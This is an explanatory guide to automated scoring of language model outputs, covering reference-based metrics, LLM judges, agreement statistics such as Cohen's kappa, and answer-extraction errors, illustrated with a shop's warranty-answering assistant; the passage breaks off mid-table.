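# Automated scoring of language model outputs: when ready-made metrics agree with human judgement and when they mislead

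## What automated scoring is and what it is compared with

Automated scoring means grading a language model's outputs with a script, so that no person has to read each one. The script may be a single line that looks for a phrase, or it may send the output to another language model to grade. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from a network of nine governments and the European Union, defines the practice as evaluation in which no person directly judges correctness on individual test items. People still make judgements beforehand when they pick the test questions, write the reference answers or the grading instructions, and decide what counts as a pass.

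Teams automate scoring because they have too many outputs to read themselves. Reading 5,000 answers at one a minute takes about 83 hours, and the team has to start again whenever someone changes the model or its instructions. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, treat human evaluation as the gold standard for human preferences but also call it "exceptionally slow and costly". Small teams can manage without automated scoring for a while. The AI company Anthropic, in *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, describes teams that get surprisingly far on manual testing and intuition, until users complain that the product feels worse after an update and the team has no way to check.

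Take a shop whose website has an assistant that answers customers from company documents. It uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG): a search step fetches passages from the documents, and a language model writes an answer from them. A customer asks, "How long is the warranty?" The reference answer, which a member of staff has checked against the documents, is "The warranty lasts two years". On different occasions the assistant might write:

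- "The warranty lasts two years."
- "Your cover runs for 24 months."
- "The warranty lasts three years."
- "The warranty lasts two years and covers accidental damage."

Suppose the documents exclude accidental damage. A person with the documents can pass the first two answers and fail the others in a few seconds. This is hard for a script because the right answer can be worded in many ways and a wrong answer can look almost the same as a right one. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) call this the Key Problem in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*. They add that the best automated tools for telling whether two sentences mean the same thing are the language models under evaluation. One way to avoid the problem is to restrict the answers. If the assistant had to choose between "one year", "two years" and "three years", a script could score it perfectly.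 But the assistant answers customers in sentences, and a multiple-choice test would never catch the invented promise about accidental damage.

The natural comparison for an automated score is the score a person would have given. NAAIMES recommends making this comparison on a representative sample of outputs, and statistics such as Cohen's kappa measure agreement after correcting for chance. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers often collect human ratings with vague or missing criteria, in which case agreement with those ratings proves little. Human scoring therefore needs care, but it remains the standard, because someone has to decide whether an answer would mislead a customer.

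### Four families of scorer

**Comparison with a reference text** needs two inputs, the output and a reference answer. The strictest version, exact match, passes an output only if it is identical to the reference. *Can LLMs Be Trusted for Evaluating RAG Systems?* (Brehme, Ströhle and Breu, 2025), a survey of 63 papers, associates exact match with very short answers, such as a single word, a number or a multiple-choice letter. Longer answers can be scored with overlap metrics, which count the words and word sequences that the two texts share, or embedding metrics, which turn each text into a list of numbers and measure how close the lists are. The "24 months" answer shares no word with the reference, so only an embedding metric has much chance of matching the two.

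**Executable tests** need something to run or inspect and an expected result. For example, SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming problems, runs a project's test suite on the model's code and passes the code only if it fixes the failing tests without breaking the others. For the warranty question there is nothing to execute, but if the same assistant can also issue refunds, a test can check the refund records. Anthropic distinguishes the transcript from the outcome. A booking agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the test checks whether the reservation exists in the database.

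**An LLM judge** is a language model that receives the question, the output and a rubric, and returns a score or a label, often with an explanation. The prompt can also include a reference answer or the source documents. A typical template in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) tells the model that it is an expert evaluator and asks for step-by-step reasoning, then a whole number from 1 to 10 for "helpfulness, accuracy, and clarity". A score of 6 would not show which of these qualities was lacking. For the shop, a better prompt would ask whether the answer gives the same duration as the reference and whether it adds anything that the documents do not support. Given the reference and the documents, a judge can in principle sort all four answers correctly. According to Anthropic, however, judges cost more than code, can give different verdicts on the same output, and need calibration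 against human graders.

A **toolkit metric**, or ready-made metric, comes with its formula, prompt and defaults already chosen. The required inputs vary by metric. *ragR* (2026), a package for the R programming language, computes four scores from logs of the question, the assistant's answer, the retrieved passages and a reference answer. One of these scores, context recall, estimates whether the passages contain the information needed to support the reference answer, so a team without reference answers cannot use it. A language model makes the judgements inside the package, so toolkit metrics differ from other scorers in who designed them. A team that installs one adopts someone else's idea of a good answer, perhaps without having read it.

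Teams can combine families of scoring methods. Brehme and colleagues describe systems that try exact match first and call a language model only when the match fails. To score a refund conversation, a team might check the database to see whether the money was refunded and use a language model to judge the tone.

### With or without a reference, one output or two

*Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) uses *J*(*a*) for the score from a judge *J* that receives only an output *a*, *J*(*a*, *r*) when the judge receives *a* with a reference *r*, and *J*(*a*, *b*) when it receives *a* with a competing output *b*.

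When the judge is given only the output, *J*(*a*), the score depends on the grading instructions and the judge's own standard for a good output. This may be enough to grade politeness or clarity, but it can't verify the length of the warranty, because "two years" and "three years" are equally fluent and a model that has never been given the shop's documents cannot determine which is right. A reference answer supplies the correct length, but someone has to write it and update it when the terms change, and live customers ask questions that have no reference answer.

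*Ragas* (Es, James and colleagues, 2023) presents a set of metrics for RAG systems that don't need human reference answers. A scorer of this kind can instead check whether the answer follows from the retrieved passages. This is useful, but it is different from checking whether the answer is correct. If the search step fetched an old leaflet that promises three years, the answer "The warranty lasts three years" follows from the passage but is still wrong.

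The other choice is whether to score outputs one at a time (pointwise) or ask which of two is better (pairwise). Zheng and colleagues describe drawbacks of both. Single scores may miss subtle differences between two answers, and they are likely to shift more than pairwise choices if the team changes the judge model. Pairwise comparison takes much more work as candidates are added, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of candidates. Four versions of the assistant make 6 pairs, and 20 versions make 190.

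The two methods can also give contradictory results. The survey *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024) describes a case where one output scores 5 and another scores 4 when judged separately, but the first does not consistently win when a judge sees both together. Pairwise choices can even be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A.

Which method to use depends on the decision. A pairwise judge suits a team choosing between two versions of the assistant's instructions, but the comparison doesn't show whether the winner is good enough to release. Either "The warranty lasts three years" or "The warranty lasts ten years" may win even if both are wrong.

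### A short history

Overlap metrics came first. BLEU (2002) scored machine translations by counting the word sequences they shared with human translations, and *ROUGE* (2004) similarly compared summaries with ideal ones written by people. Later, embedding metrics such as BERTScore relied less on exact wording. All of these need a reference text, but many questions that chatbots answer have no single one. To address this, Zheng and colleagues (2023) used strong models such as GPT-4 in place of human raters, an approach they called "LLM-as-a-judge". Ragas appeared the same year and offered ready-made metrics for RAG systems. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) introduced a tool from the research organisation RAND that generates tests to find where a given judge and rubric grade unreliably. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the US standards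 institute NIST asked for comments on a draft guide by 31 March 2026 and described consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluation as "only beginning to emerge". The NAAIMES guide, which builds on that draft, followed in July.

### Reliability and validity

*Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) applies the concepts of reliability and validity, which come from educational and psychological testing, to metrics for generated text. *Reliability* is the degree to which a score stays the same when someone measures the same thing again. *Validity* is the degree to which the score measures what people take it to measure. Random errors, which fluctuate and cancel out over many repetitions, reduce reliability, while systematic errors, which push scores in the same direction every time, reduce validity.

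A crude overlap metric is a good example of a scorer that is reliable and not valid. Let the score be the share of the reference answer's five words that also occur in the assistant's answer:

| Answer | Words shared | Score | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The warranty lasts two years." | 5 of 5 | 1.0 | yes |
| "Your cover runs for 24 months." | 0 of 5 | 0.0 | yes |
| "The warranty lasts three years." | 4 of 5 | 0.8 | no |
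| "The warranty lasts two years and covers accidental damage." | 5 of 5 | 1.0 | no |

The script prints these same four numbers every time it runs, so its repeat reliability is perfect. But it is useless for measuring whether customers get correct information, since one of the correct answers gets the lowest score and one of the wrong answers ties for the highest.

LLM judges are less consistent than this, and even a consistent judge can be wrong. A judge may give the same verdict on every run and still favour whichever answer comes first in the pair, which *Reliability without Validity* (2026) calls the "consistency–bias paradox". Chehbouni and colleagues observe that research on LLM judges has concentrated on reliability and left validity relatively unexplored. One likely reason is that anyone can run a judge twice, whereas testing validity requires outside evidence about which outputs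 are good.

Reliability also has a stricter, statistical meaning, and the two are easy to confuse. Classical test theory writes an observed score *X* as a true score *T* plus a random error *E*, and defines the reliability coefficient as the share of the variation in observed scores that comes from true differences:

reliability = variance of *T* / (variance of *T* + variance of *E*)

Suppose a judge's errors have a variance of 1. If the true quality of a batch of answers has a variance of 4, the reliability coefficient is 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8. If the answers are more similar, with a variance of 1, the coefficient falls to 0.5, even though the judge's error variance is unchanged. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, warns against treating this coefficient as a property of the judge, because it also depends on which answers are scored.

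Scoring more answers reduces random error but not systematic error. Anthropic's documentation advises developers to prefer many automatically graded questions, even with a slightly weaker signal, to a few that people grade by hand. This is sound when the errors are random, since the average over 5,000 answers is much steadier than the average over 50. But if a phrase check wrongly rejects every answer that says "24 months", adding questions makes the estimated score more precise without making it less biased.

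A poor choice of questions can also undermine validity before any scorer runs. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) uses the term *content validity* for whether a test's tasks cover all the important aspects of what it is meant to measure. NAAIMES warns that the decision to automate pushes evaluators towards whatever a machine can score easily. A shop that builds its test set this way will have many questions about durations and prices, and few about whether the assistant should have mentioned an exclusion.

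### False passes and false fails

A scorer that returns pass or fail can make two kinds of mistake. A *false pass* is a bad output that the scorer accepts, and a *false fail* is a good output that it rejects. A script that passes any answer containing "two years" makes one of each on the shop's four answers. It rejects "Your cover runs for 24 months", which is a false fail, and accepts the answer that invents cover for accidental damage, which is a false pass.

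A single accuracy figure doesn't show the difference between a script's false fail rate and its false pass rate. Suppose staff score 200 answers by hand and find 160 good and 40 bad. The script rejects 8 of the good answers and accepts 8 of the bad ones, so it agrees with the staff on 184 out of 200, or 92%. Its false fail rate is 8 out of 160, or 5%, but its false pass rate is 8 out of 40, or 20%.

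The overall pass rate looks even better than the accuracy, but only because the script's errors happen to cancel out with this mix of answers. It passes 152 good answers and 8 bad ones, for a total of 160 out of 200, the same 80% that the staff found. If an update to the assistant leaves only 100 of 200 answers good and the script's error rates stay the same, it will pass 95 good answers and 20 bad ones. The dashboard will then show 57.5% when the true rate is 50%, and the team will underestimate the damage from the update.

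The two mistakes also have different consequences. A false pass can leave a customer believing in cover that does not exist. A false fail mostly wastes a developer's time, though it can also lead the developer to change an assistant that was working. For a shop, a false pass is usually worse, and a team might accept many false fails to avoid it. Zhu recommends reporting the two rates separately (as false-accept and false-reject), both overall and for each line of the checklist that the judge applies, so that a team can see which lines to rewrite. Calculating these rates requires outputs whose correct verdicts are already known, which for free text usually means outputs that people have read and scored.

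## Scoring a sample by hand

Hand scoring comes first because a metric can only be checked against human verdicts. The shop's phrase check agreed with the staff on 92% of answers, but comparing it with their verdicts showed that it accepted a fifth of the bad ones. Reading answers also reveals faults that no one had thought to measure. For example, a shop that starts with an accuracy metric may never learn that its assistant answers questions about returns by accurately reciting the warranty terms.

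### Reading first, then writing the rubric

In *Why is "error analysis" so important in AI evals*, Husain and Shankar (2025) start by having someone read records of real conversations, write a free-form note on whatever went wrong in each, and then group the notes into types of failure. A team with no users yet can generate test conversations instead. In *How many examples do I need for an eval?*, Husain and Shankar (2026) suggest reading 100 varied conversations, with the developer personally annotating at least the first 30. After that, a language model can propose the groupings, but hamel.dev's *What parts of evals can be automated with LLMs?* (2025) warns against letting it do all the reading. If users keep complaining about "lag" and the model files this under general performance issues, the team may never notice that responses are slow.

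The failure types become the rubric. For warranty questions, raters might check whether the answer gives the duration stated in the documents, and whether it promises anything that the documents do not. In *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a review of 71 health care studies, Yang, Ko and Woo (2026) recommend splitting the judgement into separate criteria like these, defining each score level with example answers, and letting raters practise before scoring. In some of the studies, raters had trouble distinguishing neighbouring points on a scale, which is a reason to prefer a few pass/fail questions to one score out of 5 for "quality".

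### Criteria change as people read

A team can't finish the rubric before it starts scoring. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, watched nine industry practitioners use EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria and asks the user to mark outputs as good or bad. The supplied task was to extract the names of entities from 100 tweets. Five participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them began by failing any output that contained an entity that was not a proper noun. After seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns. One of these two also mentioned twice that they had given a bad grade just to stay consistent with earlier grades.

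Shankar and colleagues called this *criteria drift*. People need criteria to grade outputs, but they discover their criteria by grading. The study had nine participants in sessions of about an hour, so it can show that drift happens but not how often. An observer also can't easily tell whether someone who relaxes "all" to "most" has understood the task better or has got used to the model's mistakes. It helps to write down the reason for each change to the rubric and to rescore the earlier outputs under the new wording.

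The designers of later tools assume this drift will happen. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) presents Attune, which helps users derive scoring rules from outputs instead of asking for the rules upfront. The paper argues that finding criteria is not enough for scoring, because users also have to compare outputs across score levels to see which criteria separate, say, a 3 from a 4.

People's scores can also change when the criteria stay the same. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, asked 63 researchers to rate research ideas in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart, and included the same human-written idea in both. The reliability of the overall ratings for that idea was only 0.59 on a scale where 1 is perfect. One person's rating had to change by about 4.4 points out of 10 before the change was clearly more than noise. The average rating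 rose by 0.44 points, which was not statistically significant, so the study is better evidence that individuals are inconsistent than that standards moved in one direction. Zhang and colleagues also tuned an AI system to select ideas that matched the first-round ratings, but its apparent gains disappeared once they corrected for how each person's rating of the repeated idea had changed. A team can check its own consistency in a similar way by including a few old answers in a later batch.

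### Drawing the sample and scoring it twice

For the first reading, variety matters more than balance. But the scored sample should be random, because its pass rate is used to estimate the pass rate for all the answers. Picking answers that look interesting or drew complaints would make the assistant look worse than it is.

Arize's *How to measure human-LLM judge alignment*, a guide from a company that sells evaluation software, gives rough sample sizes. With 95% confidence, a simple proportion has a margin of error of at most about 10 percentage points from 100 answers and 5 points from 400. The worst-case margin is about 0.98/√*n*, so halving it takes four times as many answers. But when failures are rare, even a large sample may contain too few of them to show how often a script misses them. If 5% of answers are bad, a random sample of 200 contains only about ten bad ones. If a script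 accepts two of those ten, its estimated false pass rate is 20%, but the 95% interval runs from about 3% to 56%. The team can add known failures from elsewhere, as long as it keeps them in a separate set, because mixing them in would make the sample's pass rate useless as an estimate for the live product.

Two people then score the same answers blind, without seeing each other's verdicts, the automated scores, or which version of the assistant wrote each answer. Husain and Shankar would ideally have one trusted expert, a "benevolent dictator", do the reading and note-taking. Using two raters is compatible with this advice if the expert decides what counts as a good answer and the second rater tests whether anyone else can apply that decision from the written rubric.

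The raters should calculate their agreement before they discuss anything, since afterwards their verdicts are no longer independent, and then review the cases they disagreed on. Suppose the assistant writes, "The warranty lasts two years. It's a good idea to keep your receipt." One rater fails it because the documents never mention receipts, and the other passes it as harmless advice. The disagreement comes from the rubric, which required raters to fail unsupported additions. It should be revised so that they fail only additions that change what customers think they are entitled to. The raters then score a fresh batch, because they would remember the old one. In *Beyond Naturalness* (2026), a study of synthetic speech, three professional linguists followed much the same routine, rating 50 pilot samples, reviewing their disagreements together and refining the guidelines before the main scoring.

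Once the rubric is stable, the team finalizes the test set and settles each remaining dispute. With two raters, every dispute is a tie, so a third person has to decide. Arize recommends keeping the original votes. The team can later use them to check whether an automated scorer fails on clear cases or only on the ones that people also found hard.

### Cohen's kappa

Suppose two raters score 100 answers. Both pass 85, both fail 5, and they split on 10, five in each direction:

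| | B passes | B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A passes** | 85 | 5 | 90 |
| **A fails** | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| **Total** | 90 | 10 | 100 |

They agree on 90 answers out of 100, so the observed agreement *P*ₒ is 0.90. But two people who each pass 90% of answers will agree often even if they hand out their verdicts at random. Both would pass an answer with probability 0.9 × 0.9 and both would fail it with probability 0.1 × 0.1, which gives a chance agreement *P*ₑ of 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. Cohen's kappa is the share of the remaining room for agreement that the raters actually achieved:

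κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.08 / 0.18 ≈ 0.44

The drop from 0.90 to 0.44 reflects the raters' disagreement about which answers should fail. In the table, at least one rater failed 15 answers, but both raters failed only 5 of those. That is weak agreement on the cases that matter most to a shop that wants to catch bad answers.

Kappa depends heavily on the mix of passes and failures. If the raters had passed 45 answers together, failed 45 together and split evenly on the other 10, observed agreement would still be 0.90, but chance agreement would be 0.50 and kappa 0.80. The same effect appears in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), where physicians judged most answers from two small models incorrect. Their raw agreement on those answers was high, but their chance-corrected agreement was lower. James's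 guide to agreement statistics, *Counting on Consensus* (2026), describes an alternative, Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently and is steadier when one label dominates. For the table above, AC1 is 0.88, while raw agreement is 0.90 and kappa is 0.44. Because the result depends so much on the statistic, a team should publish the table along with whichever one it picks.

Conventional labels such as "moderate" or "substantial" don't show whether a kappa of 0.44 is good enough. James notes that the thresholds for these labels are not universally accepted. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) points out that a coefficient's lowest possible value depends on the number of raters and the mix of labels, so one set of cut-offs cannot fit every task. The estimate is also imprecise. For these 100 answers, the standard large-sample formula gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.16 to 0.73.

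### When to use another statistic

Cohen's kappa works for exactly two raters and treats every disagreement as equally serious. Other arrangements need other statistics:

| What the team has | Statistic |
|---|---|
| Two raters, ordered labels such as fail, partial, pass | Weighted kappa |
| Three or more raters, or gaps where some raters skipped answers | Krippendorff's alpha |
| Numerical scores whose actual values matter | Intraclass correlation |
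| Numerical scores where only the pattern of highs and lows matters | Pearson correlation |

Krippendorff's alpha is calculated from disagreement rather than agreement: α = 1 − *D*ₒ/*D*ₑ, where *D*ₒ is the observed disagreement and *D*ₑ the disagreement expected by chance. For pass/fail verdicts, each disagreement counts as 1. For numerical scores, it can count as the squared difference, so scores of 1 and 5 add 16, while scores of 4 and 5 add 1. With two raters and no missing scores, alpha is very close to kappa (0.447 for the 100 answers above).

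Intraclass correlation estimates the reliability coefficient of classical test theory from the raters' scores. It has several forms, and a report should name the one it uses. Single-rater forms estimate the reliability of one rater's score, and average forms estimate the reliability of the panel's mean score.

Pearson correlation measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together, and ignores any constant gap between them. If one rater gives four answers 1, 2, 3 and 4 and another gives them 2, 3, 4 and 5, the Pearson correlation is a perfect 1.0 even though the raters never agree. The form of intraclass correlation that measures absolute agreement gives 0.77. Pearson is therefore a poor way to check agreement between two people using the same scale, but a reasonable way to compare human scores out of 5 with a similarity metric that runs from 0 to 1.

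### Where hand scoring goes wrong

Scoring by hand takes many hours, and medical answers need doctors to score them. Attempts to save time can make the scores worse. James cites research showing that long sessions without breaks tired raters and made their answers more variable, and that flat pay per item rewarded speed over care. Tight deadlines encourage superficial judgements, which may raise agreement because two raters who both skim will miss the same things.

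Raters also take shortcuts without meaning to. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people who evaluated chatbot answers over several rounds relied on surface cues such as length and the number of references, and merged separate criteria into a few general impressions. Even when their scores were unanimous, they sometimes gave different reasons. Scripts also check some criteria better than people do. Several practitioners in the EvalGen study did not trust themselves to judge things like word count, which a line of code can check reliably.

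Vague criteria are common even where the stakes are high. Yang and colleagues reviewed 71 studies in which people judged the reliability of language models' answers to health questions. "Reliability" here means roughly whether the answers deserve trust, not whether repeated scoring gives the same result. The earliest study dated from 2023, and 70 of the 71 evaluated ChatGPT. The reviewers sorted what the studies measured into accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity, safety and consistency. They had to rely on the studies' definitions because the same name could refer to different criteria. "Usefulness" meant relevance in one study, completeness in another and clarity in a third. Five studies gave no definitions.

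Of the 71 studies, 22 used only one or two evaluators, 25 used three to five, 21 used six or more, and 3 did not report the number clearly. Most evaluators were clinicians from a single specialty, and in some studies clinicians judged whether answers were understandable or empathetic, which patients may be better able to judge. The limitation the studies reported most often was that human judgement is subjective. The review describes how researchers score by hand, but it did not grade the quality of the studies, so we can't use it to estimate how far wrong their results are.

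A better rubric would fix some of this, but experts disagree even when the criteria are written down. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 verdicts from 186 physicians judging whether chatbot answers met specific criteria. The physicians split on 22.5% of cases. They mostly agreed about clearly good and clearly bad answers and split on borderline ones, though part of this pattern is automatic because answer quality was measured using the same verdicts. Differences between physicians, such as some being harsher or more lenient, accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts.

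The most useful finding is that physicians disagreed more often when the user's question lacked context or was ambiguously phrased. They split on 28.0% of those cases, compared with 13.2% when there was no such uncertainty. When the medicine itself was uncertain, they split on 13.4%, which is almost the same. For the shop, this suggests checking the questions before blaming the raters. Raters will disagree about answers to "Is my battery covered?" if the question doesn't identify the product. But clearer questions would have a limited effect, because missing context and ambiguous phrasing explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and most of the rest remained unexplained. Borgohain and Mariathas couldn't tell how much of it came from individual physicians judging inconsistently, because no physician judged the same case twice.

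### How human agreement limits a metric's agreement

A metric can't be expected to agree perfectly with people who disagree with each other, and the realistic target varies by task. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026), physicians agreed with one another 67% of the time on one set of diagnostic cases and 95% on a set of management cases. The best proprietary LLM judge agreed with physicians 68% of the time on the diagnostic cases, about as often as another physician would, but 84% on the management cases, 11 percentage points less often.

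A metric can agree with human raters more often than they agree with each other. Suppose two raters each give the wrong verdict on a random 10% of answers, independently of each other. They will agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). A flawless scorer would agree with either rater 90% of the time, because they differ only when that rater is wrong. If three such raters vote, the majority is wrong on just 2.8% of answers, so the same scorer would agree with the majority 97.2% of the time.

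Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, works out the same idea for numerical scores. In the classical model of a true score plus a random error, averaging *J* raters leaves the true score alone and divides the variance of the error by *J*. A perfect scorer's correlation with the average then has a ceiling of √ρ, where ρ is the reliability of the average. A scorer that makes errors as large as one human's would reach √(ρ₁ρ), where ρ₁ is the reliability of a single rater. If true scores and individual errors both have a variance of 4, the figures are:

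| Raters averaged | Reliability of the average | Perfect scorer | Scorer as good as one human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.67 |

A metric that correlates at 0.65 with the average of five raters would therefore do as well as another person, and one that reaches 0.80 would do better but could still improve. Uto checked the theory by simulating 1,000 responses scored from 0 to 10. At one fairly high level of rater error, two simulated raters agreed with a weighted kappa of 0.68, while a scorer that knew every true score reached 0.89 against their average.

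*Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) applies this to fluency scores for language learners, with a panel of 80 raters. Pairs of raters correlated at only 0.39 on average, and a single trained rater correlated at 0.62 with the panel's average. The panel's average had a reliability of 0.98. The automated scorer beat the single-rater level, which could not have been shown with one rater as the standard. A team can find that level in its own data by correlating each rater with the average of the others, as *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) does. The average has to exclude the rater being compared, whose errors would otherwise appear on both sides and inflate the correlation.

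Averaging raters' scores only cancels errors that are independent. If all staff learned the warranty terms from the same outdated leaflet, ten of them will make the same mistakes as one, and their agreement will hide those mistakes. Raters' individual habits can also affect how many raters are needed. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that, on one dataset and one measure, the best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100 once the analysis accounted for how each rater behaves across items. Few product teams could afford either number. When people really disagree, for example about whether a joke in a refund email is friendly or flippant, an average may describe nobody's opinion, and the spread of votes is more informative.

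The German clinical study used several physicians without having all of them score every answer. It combined dense ratings on a core set of answers with targeted extra ratings elsewhere, so that no single physician set the standard. The shop could save work in a similar way by having three people score 50 answers and one of them score the rest. It could then use the 50 to estimate how far to trust that person's scores.

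## Comparing text with a reference answer

Once a team has a hand-scored sample, it can test scorers on it. The cheapest scorers compare the text of the output with a reference answer. Most take a few lines of code and give the same result every time, so it makes sense to check how well they agree with the hand scores before paying for an LLM judge.

### Exact match and answer extraction

Exact match requires identical text, so scripts usually normalise the output and the reference first, for instance by ignoring capitals and punctuation so that "Two years." matches "two years". *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) also accepts listed aliases. The shop could list "2 years" and "24 months", but not every sentence a chatty assistant might write.

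Models also tend to surround the answer with other text, so the script has to find the answer first. Typically the prompt asks for a fixed ending such as "Final answer: B", and a regular expression (a search pattern for text) extracts the answer from it. Models don't always comply, so scripts end up with several patterns. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) tries five in order on multiple-choice replies. As printed, the first one takes whatever letter follows "answer" and a space, so from "The answer is B" it extracts the "i" of "is". A language model then extracts the letter again and its result takes precedence, so the error probably had little effect there, but a team that used only the patterns would mark a right answer wrong.

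Differences in number format can also cause scoring errors. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) describes a script for maths problems in several languages that takes the last number after a fixed phrase, treats a point as the decimal mark and drops the zeros after it. This rule would turn 1.000, which means one thousand in German, into 1.

### Right answers marked wrong

A script can fail to find the answer in a model's reply, or find it but fail to match it to an equivalent reference answer. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of error. They ran 36 open-weight models on 15 English benchmarks and prompted each model to end its reply with "Final answer:" followed by the answer. Their script then used exact match for multiple choice, ROUGE-L, a word-overlap metric, for answers taken from a passage, and Math-Verify, which checks mathematical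 equivalence, for maths. They compared the script's results with the judgements of a large language model given the question, the reply and the reference. That model agreed with human annotators on 97.5% of 3,212 annotations, so it is a good substitute for human judgement on these tasks.

They also trained a small classifier to do the script's job, and tried using it only when extraction failed. The table gives the share of verdicts that were right:

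| Task | Script | Script, with classifier if extraction fails | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 88.8% | 90.5% | 97.7% |
| Answers from a passage | 73.0% | 75.2% | 89.2% |
| Maths | 87.3% | 89.9% | 93.9% |

The last column slightly overstates the classifier's performance, because the same language model supplied both the training labels and the correct verdicts. The middle column is more useful to a team that scores with a script. Recovering the replies that the script couldn't parse barely helped, so most of the errors must have come from the later comparison with the reference answer, and a team that counts only parsing failures would miss them.

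Two replies from the study illustrate the difference. Asked "What is the ISA?", one model correctly answered that it is Identity Structure Analysis and described it at some length, but never wrote "Final answer:", so the script found no answer. Another model solved a geometry problem and wrote "Final answer:" followed by the correct value, 45. The script found this answer but rejected it because the number was inside formatting commands that draw a box around it.

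These errors lower some models' scores much more than others'. On multiple choice, the script understated the accuracy of Qwen-3 32B by 23.8 percentage points and dropped it about 18 places in the ranking of 36, while the much smaller Gemma-3 4B lost no points and rose 6 places. On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, Llama-3 70B lost 73.1 points, nearly all because the script couldn't find its answers. Adding more questions would not fix this, because the errors are systematic. Rigid matching can also make a model look more sensitive to the wording of a prompt than it is.

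Researchers disagree about whether a reply that the script can't parse should count as wrong. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* counts it as wrong because following the format is partly a test of following instructions. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues accept that formatting is a real skill but don't want it to affect a score for knowledge or mathematics. For the shop, the choice depends on who or what reads the output, since a customer doesn't need a fixed format but a program that copies the warranty period into a form does. Reporting unparsed replies separately from wrong ones lets readers calculate the score either way.

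To find these errors, staff can read a random sample of the fails, with the raw reply, the extracted answer and the reference side by side. Suppose the script fails 1,000 of 5,000 answers, and staff read 50 of those fails and find that 10 were right. Then roughly 200 of the fails are right, and the true pass rate is nearer 84% than 80%, provided that the passes are correct. Staff should also read some passes, because a loose pattern can extract the correct letter from a reply that chose a different one.

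Sorting failed answers by cause shows what to fix. *LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge* (2025) includes an example report in which a language model did this sorting. The largest group, with 13 answers, had the right meaning in a different format or wording, and the next largest, with 5, named the wrong entity. In that case, the scorer needed most of the fixing. Reading the failed answers can also show that the scorer is not at fault. After *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* improved its answer extraction for Korean, the remaining failures were replies with no valid final answer.

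A language model that extracts answers needs the same check. *LogicSkills* (2026) sampled 100 extractions and had GPT-4o flag any that misrepresented the reply. A person reviewed the five it flagged and found one clear error and one ambiguous case, for an accuracy of 98–99%. But the person checked only ten of the 95 unflagged extractions, so the figure is right only if GPT-4o missed very few errors.

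### Scoring the options by probability

With multiple-choice questions, a script can avoid extraction altogether. It gives the model the question, reads off how probable each option is as a continuation, and counts the most probable one as the model's answer. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026) does this for maths questions with three options. An option *y* made of ℓ tokens (words or pieces of words) gets the score

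log-likelihood(*y*) = Σ log *p*(*y*ⱼ | question, *y*₁ … *y*ⱼ₋₁), summed over *j* = 1 … ℓ

Each extra token adds a negative number to the sum, so long options tend to score lower. Dividing the sum by the number of tokens, ℓ, corrects for this and can change which option scores highest. Suppose one option has two tokens with probability 0.3 each and another has five tokens with probability 0.5 each. The short option has the higher sum (−2.41 against −3.47), but the long option has the higher average (−0.69 against −1.20).

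The script can also score just the option's letter. *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (2025) describes both methods. Letter scoring shows the model all the options at once, while text scoring pairs each option with the question alone. A common shortcut is to look only at the first token of the reply. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) describes two ways this goes wrong. The reply may begin "I believe the answer is A", so that its first token is "I", or it may start with "A" as an ordinary English article.

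Probability scoring requires access to the model's probabilities, so *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* had to let closed models generate text instead. Probability scoring also shows only which supplied option the model gives the highest probability, and the shop's assistant might write something different to a customer.

### Counting shared words

For answers in sentences, overlap metrics give partial credit. **Token F1** treats each text as a bag of words and combines two fractions:

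precision *P* = shared words / words in the output

recall *R* = shared words / words in the reference

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

The crude overlap score in the first section was recall alone, which is why the invented promise about accidental damage got full marks. Precision lowers the score for added words. With "The warranty lasts two years" as the reference:

| Answer | *P* | *R* | F1 | Correct? |
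|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The warranty lasts two years." | 5/5 | 5/5 | 1.00 | yes |
| "The warranty lasts five years." | 4/5 | 4/5 | 0.80 | no |
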